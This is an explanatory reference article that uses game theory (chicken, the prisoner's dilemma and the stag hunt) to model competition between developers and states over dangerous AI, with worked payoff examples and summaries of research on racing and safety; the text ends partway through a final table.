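# Chicken and brinkmanship as a model of competition over dangerous AI

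## The game of chicken beside the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Chicken is a model of confrontation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each of two sides most wants the other to give way, and both get their worst outcome if neither does. The name comes from a dare between drivers. Political scientists began using the model during the Cold War to think about nuclear crises. It now also appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, where companies and states compete to build systems that many of their builders consider dangerous. The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, and Elon Musk have each put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.

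People who believe AI is dangerous and build it anyway tend to say that a rival would build it if they did not. This treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is the wrong game for a contest between states over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that such a race would bring dangers, including loss of control, that a state bent on survival should want to avoid. They call the contest a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, in which each side would rather stop if it could count on the other to stop. Chicken is a third candidate. The choice of game matters because a developer that announces a pause on its own gives its rival a reason to pause too in a stag hunt, but a reason to race in chicken.

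### The driving game

The best-known use of chicken as a picture of nuclear policy is in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). Russell was attacking what the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, called brinkmanship, the practice of deliberately raising the risk of a shared disaster, step by step, so that the rival gives way first. In the game, two very fast cars start towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line. The driver who swerves first becomes, in Russell's phrase, "an object of contempt". Russell observed that respectable people find the game decadent when boys play it, though the boys risk only their own lives, yet each side admires the wisdom and courage of its own statesmen when they play it with hundreds of millions of other lives. He blamed both sides, and expected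 them to play a few times without misfortune until neither could bear to lose face and war followed.

When chicken is applied to AI, the drivers are two developers or two states. Racing means continuing to develop more capable AI at full speed despite a known risk of catastrophe. Swerving means slowing or stopping while the rival keeps racing. The crash is a disaster from unsafe AI that ruins both sides, whichever of them caused it.

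Chicken is an imperfect model of competition over dangerous AI. A driver who swerves loses little besides face, but a company that yields may lose its market, and a state may fear for its security. The drivers decide once, within seconds and in plain view of each other, while AI developers decide repeatedly over years and see only part of each other's work. A developer racing alone could also still build something it cannot control, whereas a car alone on the road has nothing to hit. This last difference is big enough to invalidate the model, which only applies if racing alone is much safer than racing together.

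### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Game theorists describe a situation like this by assigning each side a numerical payoff for every combination of moves, with higher numbers for outcomes that side prefers. If each side can either race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes. T (temptation) is a side's payoff when it races alone, and R (reward) is its payoff when both hold back by slowing or stopping. S (sucker) is its payoff when it alone holds back, and P (punishment) is its payoff when both race. P can reflect a risk of catastrophe rather than a certainty. If a joint race had a one in ten chance of a catastrophe with a payoff of −100, and otherwise left both sides where they began, with a payoff of 0, P would be −10.

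A side's best reply is the move that pays it most, given what the other does. This depends on whether T exceeds R if the rival holds back, and whether P exceeds S if the rival races. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own. The mathematician John Nash proved that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, but an equilibrium isn't necessarily a good result. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, describe the discomfort caused by the finding that two rational players can both do worse than two irrational ones.

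The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. A. W. Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, made up its story for psychology students. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a nuclear version. Building the bomb takes 1 from a side's payoff, and a side that gets it first can take 2 from its rival. A side therefore gets 1 if it alone builds and −2 if only its rival does. Each side gets −1 if both build and 0 if neither does. Whatever the rival does, a side does better by 1 if it builds, so both build and end up with −1. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes the same structure in national defence, which every citizen would like the others to pay for. The state solves that problem by taxing everyone,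 but nobody can levy such a tax on states.

It is easy to mistake a situation for a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out a possible outcome. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to extend a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared three cases: Britain alone builds, Russia alone builds, or both build. It favoured building but omitted the case in which neither built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. The argument "If we don't build it, they will" omits the same case. In a true prisoner's dilemma, including it would not change the advice, though it would show what both sides were giving up. In a stag hunt, however, both sides like that outcome best.

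The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Nobody prefers the rabbit, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a nuclear version about using bombs, whereas the earlier example was about building them. Each side can retaliate after an attack, though less strongly than if it had also struck. A side gets 0 if both refrain, −2 if it strikes a rival that meant to refrain, −4 if both strike at the same time, and −5 if it refrains while the other strikes. Each side therefore prefers peace if it expects peace, and prefers to strike if it expects a strike.

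Chicken is the prisoner's dilemma with the last two payoffs the other way round.

| Game | Ordering of payoffs | Best reply if the rival races | Best reply if the rival holds back | Equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Race | Hold back | Joint restraint, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Yield | Race | One races and the other yields, either way round |

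### A game of chicken worked through

In this example, T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10. A side that races alone wins a modest prize, a side that yields to a rival that races loses the same amount, and a joint race is ten times worse for each side than yielding. The first number in each cell is one's own payoff, and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
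| **Race** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose one side races and the other yields. The racer would drop from 1 to 0 by holding back, and the yielder would drop from −1 to −10 by racing, so neither gains by switching. The same holds with the roles reversed. Joint restraint is unstable because either side can go from 0 to 1 by racing, and a joint race is unstable because either side can go from −10 to −1 by yielding. That leaves two one-sided equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which side races.

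Joint restraint is unstable in chicken, which bothered scholars of the Cold War because the superpowers mostly left each other alone. Zagare and Slantchev report that the economist Thomas Schelling argued that they held back because each feared an escalation that neither could control.

There is a third equilibrium, a mixed one, in which each side leaves its move to chance. Let q be the probability that the rival races. Racing then earns (1 − q)T + qP on average, and holding back earns (1 − q)R + qS. If one of these were larger, a side would simply pick it, so a side randomises only when the two are equal. Solving for q gives

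q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

T − R is what a side gains by racing against a rival that holds back, and S − P is what it saves by holding back against a rival that races. Here they are 1 and 9, so q, the probability that each side races, is 10%. Both sides race at once 1% of the time, both hold back 81% of the time, and only one races the remaining 18% of the time.

Governments don't make such decisions at random, so it is more natural to read q as a threshold in what a side believes about its rival. A side should yield if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 10%, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. In the mixed equilibrium each side averages −0.1, against 0 under joint restraint. The one-sided wins and losses cancel out, so the whole shortfall comes from the 1% chance that both sides race. That 1% applies to a single confrontation. Over fifty independent confrontations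 between the same two sides, the chance of at least one joint race would be about 40%, which is roughly what worried Russell.

If the catastrophe is ten times worse, with P = −100, yielding to a racer saves 99 instead of 9, and q falls to 1%. Both sides then race only 0.01% of the time. Because the disaster is ten times worse but a hundred times rarer, the expected loss from it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and both sides are better off than they were with the smaller catastrophe.

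This comfort depends on both sides seeing the danger accurately. Two developers who mistook a true payoff of −100 for −2 would each race half the time, so both would race a quarter of the time. People in the field disagree so widely about the risk that an error of that size seems plausible.

### How the predictions differ

Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken in a 1971 article, "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics", which Zagare (2018) calls seminal in *The Deterrence Project*. Snyder and Paul Diesing went on to test models of this sort against sixteen case studies of international crises. According to Zagare and Slantchev's history, scholars of the period used the prisoner's dilemma to help explain why states run costly arms races that leave neither of them safer, and drew on chicken for advice on how to bargain in a crisis. Competition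 over AI looks a bit like both games, with a long build-up and possibly a moment of extreme danger at the end. Jervis added the stag hunt to the comparison of the two games.

| Change | Chicken | Stag hunt | One-shot prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A side learns that its rival will hold back | It races | It holds back too | No change: it races |
| A joint race becomes more catastrophic | Both race less often, if the stakes stay fixed | Less trust is enough for joint restraint | No change, until P falls below S and the game becomes chicken |
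| A side can move first, in full view | It races, and the rival yields | It holds back, and the rival follows | No use: the rival races anyway |
| A side reassures its rival | The rival may exploit it | The rival can afford to hold back | No effect |
| A side convinces its rival that it will race regardless | The rival yields | The rival races | No effect |

Suppose inspectors confirm that a rival developer has stopped training new models. In a stag hunt, this gives the other side reason to stop too. Jervis valued inspection for such cases, where each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* concludes that a treaty between such parties would strictly need only verification and assurance, not enforcement. In chicken, the same report makes racing more attractive. With the payoffs of the worked example, a side that is 95% sure its rival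 will hold back expects 0.45 from racing and −0.05 from holding back. A treaty would need a penalty for cheating greater than T − R, which inspectors alone would not provide.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the report changes nothing. Michael Taylor and Robert Axelrod showed in the 1970s and 1980s that the same players can sustain cooperation when they meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds. It is unclear how far this helps with AI, because a race that one side expects to win for good has few later rounds.

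In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) write that a side turns aggressive in a stag hunt because it fears the other, and in chicken because it does not fear the other. Economists call the two sides' moves strategic complements in the stag hunt, where more aggression by one makes aggression more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes in chicken, where it makes aggression less attractive.

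Making the catastrophe worse affects each game differently. In the bomb-building example, if the payoff from a standoff fell from −1 to −1.9, each side would still build. Below −2, losing out becomes less bad than a standoff and the game turns into chicken, a shift that Jervis describes for any conflict whose consequences become bad enough. In a stag hunt, a worse joint outcome means that each side needs less trust in the other to hold back. In the bomb-using example, refraining is the better choice once a side thinks it at least one-third likely that the other will refrain. If the payoff from striking at the same time were −4.5 instead of −4, that threshold would fall to one-fifth.

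All of this assumes that only a joint race adds danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* instead assumes that a developer that builds alone runs the same risk of doom as one that wins a contested race. A worse catastrophe then lowers both T, the payoff from building alone, and P, the payoff when both race, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt without passing through chicken. The switch comes at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Whether AI competition can be a game of chicken therefore depends largely on how much more dangerous it is for two developers to race than for one to build alone.

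Even within chicken, making a crash worse can make crashes more common. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two states contest a territory, and each may stake a claim that it cannot take back. When war becomes more destructive, a state can claim more because its opponent will concede more to avoid fighting. The bigger prize draws more challenges, and the chance of war can rise. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may be why the Cold War saw so many provocations. The formula for q shows how a worse crash could lead to more crashes. In the worked example, if the payoff from a joint race falls from −10 to −20 but the winner can extract three times as much from the loser, so that T is 3 and S is −3, each side races 15% of the time instead of 10%, and joint races become more than twice as common.

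Chicken differs most from the other two games in the effect of moving first. A player who visibly commits to racing leaves the rival to choose between payoffs of −1 and −10. Baliga and Sjöström retell a story in which Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor during the Berlin crisis that the city was not worth a war to the United States. The visitor asked if it was worth one to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". The Soviets were already in place, so the other side would have to decide whether to risk a war. In a stag hunt, the first mover does best by visibly holding back, and gains nothing at the rival's expense.

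In practice, moving first often also improves a player's odds if there is a fight. Baliga and Sjöström find that when this advantage is large and conflict does little harm, their territorial game behaves like a stag hunt, because losing land hurts a player more than gaining the same amount helps, so fear outweighs greed. The game behaves like chicken when conflict does great harm, and it can also do so when the players cannot usefully divide the prize. A decisive lead in AI, if there is such a thing, seems closer to an indivisible prize than to a strip of land. That would count in favour of chicken, though only by analogy, since their model is about territory.

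The right message to send a rival also depends on the game. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that the Soviets were "of sound mind" and knew they could not launch a successful attack. Jervis considers this the right kind of reassurance for a rival that might attack out of fear. He also gives a warning, which applies fully in chicken, that a side that seems to have no choice but to cooperate encourages the other to threaten a breakdown and demand more.

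Games like the stag hunt and games like chicken also differ in which third parties can influence the outcome. Baliga and Sjöström summarise their earlier work, which found that hawkish outsiders can set off a spiral of fear in a game like the stag hunt simply by what they say. Hawks have no such power in a game like chicken, where doves can instead persuade one side to back down.

Threats are characteristic of chicken, but they are hard to make credible. If a developer vows to race whatever happens, its rival will yield only if it believes the developer would race into a catastrophe that the developer itself considers worse than yielding. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* finds the same flaw in older theories of nuclear deterrence, which had to assume that states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others.

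## The case that competition over dangerous AI is chicken

Competition between AI developers is a game of chicken if each would like to race alone but would rather lose than race against a rival that will not stop. A company or state would plausibly like to race alone if it expects wealth or power from advanced AI and thinks it can probably keep the AI under control. The second preference is harder to believe, because a developer that stays in the race has a chance of winning. The argument for it is that rivalry makes development more dangerous. Developers that fear being overtaken hurry and skimp on safety, so the added risk of catastrophe from joining a race may outweigh the chance of winning.

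### Dropping out at 99% risk

In an August 2019 exchange between two commenters on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one compared AI to an atomic bomb that would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world if its makers got it wrong. The commenter ranked somebody getting it wrong as the worst outcome, a rival getting it right as better, and one's own side getting it right as best, but allowed that a cynical enough actor might prefer the end of the world to a rival's victory. If each team can gain speed by accepting a little more risk, the contest resembles a dollar auction, in which the second-highest bidder also has to pay and so keeps bidding to avoid paying for nothing. The commenter concluded that in equilibrium everyone would abandon caution and go as fast as possible.

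The other commenter doubted it. Suppose one team is running a 99% risk of disaster and its rival, slightly ahead, is running a 98% risk. If the first team committed to stopping, its rival would have nobody left to beat and could slow down, cutting the risk to about 1%. If the first team values disaster at 0 and its own success at 1, carrying on and finishing first is worth 0.01. Stopping is worth 0.99 times the value it places on the rival's success, so stopping is better unless it values that success barely more than disaster.

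The first commenter conceded that a team can back down, which the dollar auction doesn't allow, but said the teams would then be playing something like chicken. Each would want to force the other to back down first, because the team that stays in gets the technology.

The argument depends heavily on the drop from 98% to 1%. If the rival carried on at 98% after its competitor stopped, stopping would be better only for a team that valued the rival's success at more than half of its own. For the drop to occur, the rival must have been reckless because of the race, and it must know that the race is over. The second commenter did assume that each team knows what the other is doing.

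The atomic bomb project offers a precedent for ranking defeat above a shared catastrophe, as players in chicken do. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, on hearing that a bomb might make the ocean explode. Compton wrote that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He later decided he would stop the project if the chance of such a catastrophe was more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision pure fantasy, because the real uncertainty was over whether the physicists had picked the right model, and suggests that 1% might have been more realistic. Compton's remark is still good evidence that someone with every reason to fear losing a race can rank the outcomes this way.

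### Why equal risks rule out chicken

A payoff model makes it possible to say how much extra danger the argument needs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, has a convenient one. Each side either builds superintelligence or doesn't, and if neither does, both get 0. If one side builds, it loses control of its AI with probability a, and both sides then get the catastrophe payoff D. Otherwise the builder gets W, for winning, and the other side gets L, for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the winner loses control with the same probability a. The four payoffs are

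T = (1 − a)W + aD

R = 0

S = (1 − a)L + aD

P = (1 − a)(W + L)/2 + aD.

In its main version, the essay sets L equal to −W, on the assumption that the winner's gain is the loser's loss. A side wants to race alone when T is above 0, which happens when a is below W/(W − D). This formula gives the essay's thresholds of 10% and 1%, at which its prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt.

The model can never produce chicken, which requires S to exceed P. Here

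P − S = (1 − a)(W − L)/2,

which is positive whenever winning is better than losing and catastrophe is not certain. A side that joins the race swaps certain defeat for an even chance of victory, and the danger stays exactly as it was. Nobody who believed that would yield to a racer, however terrible the catastrophe.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first, stated in a footnote to the essay, is that the first superintelligence to come online can defeat any later one or prevent it from appearing, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The second is that the winner of a close race is as careful as a developer with no rival, which follows from using the same a in every case. In a comment under the essay, its author considers what happens if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, and finds that pausing can then be the best choice whatever the rival does, over a range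 of high risks. The comment doesn't mention chicken, but the same change can produce it at lower risks if the loser's AI is as likely to fail as the winner's and a side loses somewhat less by losing the race than it gains by winning. Chicken still can't arise in the essay's main version, where that loss and gain are equal.

### Separate risks for racing alone and racing together

The extension that follows is this reference's own. It keeps the essay's payoffs but separates the solo risk, a, which is the chance of catastrophe when one side races alone, from the joint-race risk, b, which is the chance when both race. Only one payoff changes:

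P = (1 − b)(W + L)/2 + bD.

In this example, winning is worth 10, losing −2, catastrophe −100 and joint restraint 0. If the solo risk is 5%, a side that races alone has a 95% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of −100, so its expected payoff, T, is 4.5. A side that yields has a 95% chance of −2 and a 5% chance of −100, so its expected payoff, S, is −6.9. Each side is equally likely to win a joint race. If the joint-race risk is also 5%, the expected payoff from racing together, P, is −1.2, and each side races whatever the other does. If the joint-race risk is 20%, P falls to −16.8, which is much worse than yielding, and the game is chicken. The game becomes chicken when the joint-race risk rises above about 10.5%.

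| Solo risk | Joint-race risk | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.5 | 0 | −6.9 | −1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 4.5 | 0 | −6.9 | −16.8 | Chicken |
| 10% | 10% | −1 | 0 | −11.8 | −6.4 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 30% | −1 | 0 | −11.8 | −27.2 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

At a solo risk of 10%, racing alone has a negative payoff, so neither side wants to be the only one that builds. If a joint race is no riskier than a solo one, a side would still race if it expected its rival to, because an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat. If the risk of a joint race is 30%, the side no longer has that reason to race.

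For competition over AI to be chicken, then, the solo risk has to be low enough for racing alone to be worthwhile, which with these payoffs means below about 9.1%. The joint race also has to be dangerous enough, compared with a solo race, that

b − a > (1 − a) × [(W − L)/2] / [(W + L)/2 − D].

The left side is the risk that rivalry adds. On the right, (W − L)/2 is what a competitor gains by having an even chance of victory instead of certain defeat, and (W + L)/2 − D is how much worse a catastrophe is than the average result of a race that ends safely. With a solo risk of 5%, the right side is 5.5 percentage points.

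That is a small increase. Suppose that two developers are each as careful as they would have been alone, that each independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that either one's failure would ruin both. The chance that at least one fails is 9.75%, just short of the 10.5% at which the game becomes chicken. A little corner-cutting would push the risk past that threshold. But if the first superintelligence makes all later ones harmless, the whole increase has to come from haste.

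How bad it would be to lose matters at least as much. A payoff of −2 describes a mild defeat, and many people who favour racing expect something far worse. The LessWrong essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the risk of doom is well above 50%, because a side whose rival has secretly built an aligned AI cannot retaliate. The table keeps the solo risk at 5% and changes only the payoff from losing.

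| Payoff from losing | Joint-race risk above which yielding to a racer is better |
|---|---|
| −2 | 10.5% |
| −10 (as bad as winning is good) | 14.5% |
| −50 (half as bad as catastrophe) | 40.6% |
| −100 (as bad as catastrophe) | None |

A government that regards a rival's victory as no better than extinction should never yield to a rival that is racing, and no evidence about the danger of racing would change that. A larger prize also strengthens the case for racing, though by less. If winning is worth 50 instead of 10, and losing is again worth −2, the threshold rises from 10.5% to about 25%. People who agree about the technical risk can therefore disagree about whether they are playing chicken, because they have different views of what life would be like under the winner.

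The game changes again when the joint-race risk is so low that both sides would rather race each other than stop together. In the worked example, where the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, this happens when the risk is below about 3.8%, which puts P above 0. The LessWrong essay calls this a deadlock. No treaty can help because neither side wants one.

Chicken also leaves considerable danger even when one side yields. In the example with risks of 5% and 20%, one side yields in each one-sided equilibrium while the other races, exposing both to a 5% risk of catastrophe. The side that yields also loses the contest, but it should still yield if it thinks its rival is more than 31% likely to race.

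### Whether competition makes development more dangerous

The case for chicken therefore requires the risk to be much higher when both sides race than when only one does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the usual reasons for expecting this: a side that values speed highly has to give up some safety for it, and rapid development leaves society less time to adapt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a related idea in its model of two firms, where there is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out how much safety rivals would give up for speed.

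*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early attempt from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

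The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the enmity, e, multiplied by the safety level, s, because the AI may fail. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain equals the cost when

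s = μ/(en),

or when safety reaches its maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80% risk. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, as it could gain nothing by choosing less. The whole danger comes from competition.

This is the gap between solo and joint-race risk that chicken requires, but whether a team would act on it depends on enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors don't let teams withdraw, but that option is simple to add for two teams with the formula above. Suppose μ and enmity are both 0.5. A joint race then carries a 50% risk of disaster and is worth 0.375 to each team. A team that withdraws leaves its rival to develop AI alone and in complete safety, and gets 0.5, so it does better by withdrawing. If enmity is 1, a joint race is worth 0.125 and withdrawing is worth nothing.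 At this μ, withdrawal is the better reply when enmity is between about 0.3 and 0.8. Below that range the teams are friendly enough to race fairly safely, and above it they hate losing too much to withdraw.

Armstrong and colleagues were more struck by the effect of information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, their formulas give no risk when nobody knows anyone's capability, a 33% risk when each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk when everyone knows everything. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to cut safety. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case weak teams take the risks, and if capability matters enough, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

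In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It models two states developing a dangerous military technology, with the same trade-off between safety and performance. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably a lead in performance produces a win. A state whose net performance is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6. When decisiveness is near zero, neither state takes any risk, because reducing safety would hardly improve its chances of winning. Risk rises with decisiveness when each state knows only its own capability, and also when neither state knows even its own. When capabilities are public, risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by luck, though the paper doesn't prove that risk rises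 steadily in between.

Luck also changes the conclusion about secrecy. A state that learns its rival's capability may find that the two are far apart, so both can take fewer risks, or that they are close, so both cut safety sharply. In the paper's main numerical example, public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above 6. An inspection scheme could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

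Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments thought they could forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the Americans later carried out the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. In the missile race of the 1950s, Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built up its own force. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak tests of the model, because the paper offers only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap in capability. Also, the danger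 in the missile race was a larger arsenal, whereas the model is about accidents in development.

One of the paper's extensions concerns the assumption that ruled out chicken in the LessWrong model. Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's safety count as well as the winner's, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. Both states then choose less safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and safety was not already at its maximum, the formula gives a safety level 45% lower when both sides' efforts count equally than when only the winner's counts. A second developer does more harm in this version than in one where the loser's work is irrelevant.

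In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom from the resulting AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that same critical number. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago news article about the paper, reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are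 few firms, since each then has enough for both speed and safety.

This supports the premise of the case for chicken, but not its conclusion. In chicken, firms would leave a race once it became bad enough. Dziuda says firms stay because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that players will race however large the catastrophe, because winner and loser suffer it alike. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too, whereas in chicken they would speed up.

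The models differ on how many competitors are most dangerous. In Polborn's earlier paper, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology, looser restrictions make it stronger, and the least careful player alone determines the chance of catastrophe. A single developer would be more careful than two, but a third competitor makes the race less reckless, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. Two competitors are the worst case as long as the most reckless player would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from the prize. The later paper's result depends on new entrants dividing a fixed pool of resources, which Polborn's earlier model doesn't include. The difference matters little for a game of chicken between two sides, since in both papers rivalry between two is more dangerous than development by one.

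Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivalry as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that once one participant chose unsafe development, the other became more likely to do so. It also reports that participants' general attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices after controlling for position and past moves. These results come from exploratory analyses and concern private risk, so the experiment shows how competition makes people less cautious, but not whether they would give way to avoid a disaster that ruins everyone.

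*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. It models AI companies from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human experts in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more. In the main calibration, a year's worth of this knowledge cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. Two racing companies take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and three take 18 months, with a 75% chance. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, development takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. The 18 months and 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the absolute figures mean less than the differences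 between them.

By Gan's formula, a company with no rivals would choose the same pace as the common rule. With a solo risk of 6% and a joint-race risk of 53%, the payoffs in the worked example become 3.4 for racing alone, −7.9 for yielding and −51.1 for a joint race. These payoffs make the game chicken by a wide margin. But the solo risk is 6% only if the company left in the race slows down, taking 69 months to do what it would otherwise have done in 28. If it kept its old pace, the risk would still be 53%, racing alone would be worth −48.3, and the game would be a stag hunt.

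## Two objections: yielding may buy no safety, and racing alone may not pay

Both preferences that define chicken are open to doubt. A side that yields still suffers if its rival builds an AI that the rival can't control, so yielding may not make that side safer. If so, yielding to a rival that races (S) is no better than both sides racing (P). And if a lone developer would probably lose control of its AI anyway, nobody should want to race alone, because racing alone (T) is then no better than both sides holding back (R).

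### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

David Tan, a finance scholar, makes the case that yielding buys no safety in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states compete for a prize V, the value of AGI to whichever deploys it first. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. (D is a positive number here, the size of the loss.) The probability π rises with the time spent on safety research. In the strictest version the winner takes everything, so the state that comes second gets nothing if the AGI works and shares the disaster if it doesn't:

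Leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/π.

Suppose that I is 1, π is 80% and D is 100. A state then wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 1.25. If the prize is worth 10, leading is worth −13 and following −20, so leading is better by 7. If the disaster is ten times worse, leading is worth −193 and following −200, so leading is still better by 7.

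A state with no rival would get 0 from never deploying, so it would deploy only if V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 26.25 with these numbers. For any prize between 1.25 and 26.25, rivalry therefore pushes a state to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had built one. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse raises the top of the range to 251.25. He concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that made everyone more afraid of a larger one, would not slow the race unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

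Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There V is the value of a successful first strike, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate. A state that waits survives, with a payoff of about 0, so it should strike only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With the same numbers, the threshold is 26.25. It rises to 251.25 if nuclear war is ten times worse, and to 910 if D stays at 100 but the strike has only a 10% chance of success. An attack is therefore easier to deter when nuclear war would be worse or when the arsenal is more likely to survive a strike.

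The formula for the nuclear threshold is the same as the one for an AI developer with no rival, because in both cases waiting is worth nothing. The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI therefore comes entirely from Tan's assumption that a nuclear rival stays put while a state waits, but an AI rival deploys. If an AI rival held back for as long as the state did, the state would have no reason to deploy for a prize below 26.25. Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

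In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he gives a more emotive reason for racing: states regard certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formal model doesn't include this assumption. A follower whose rival succeeds gets 0, the same as if nobody had built AGI, so the only incentive to race is the prize.

Tan's payoffs translate into the four used for chicken under the assumption that each state has an even chance of leading if both race. The table keeps π at 80% and D at 100.

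| Value of the prize | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13 | 0 | −20 | −16.5 | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 11 | 0 | −20 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
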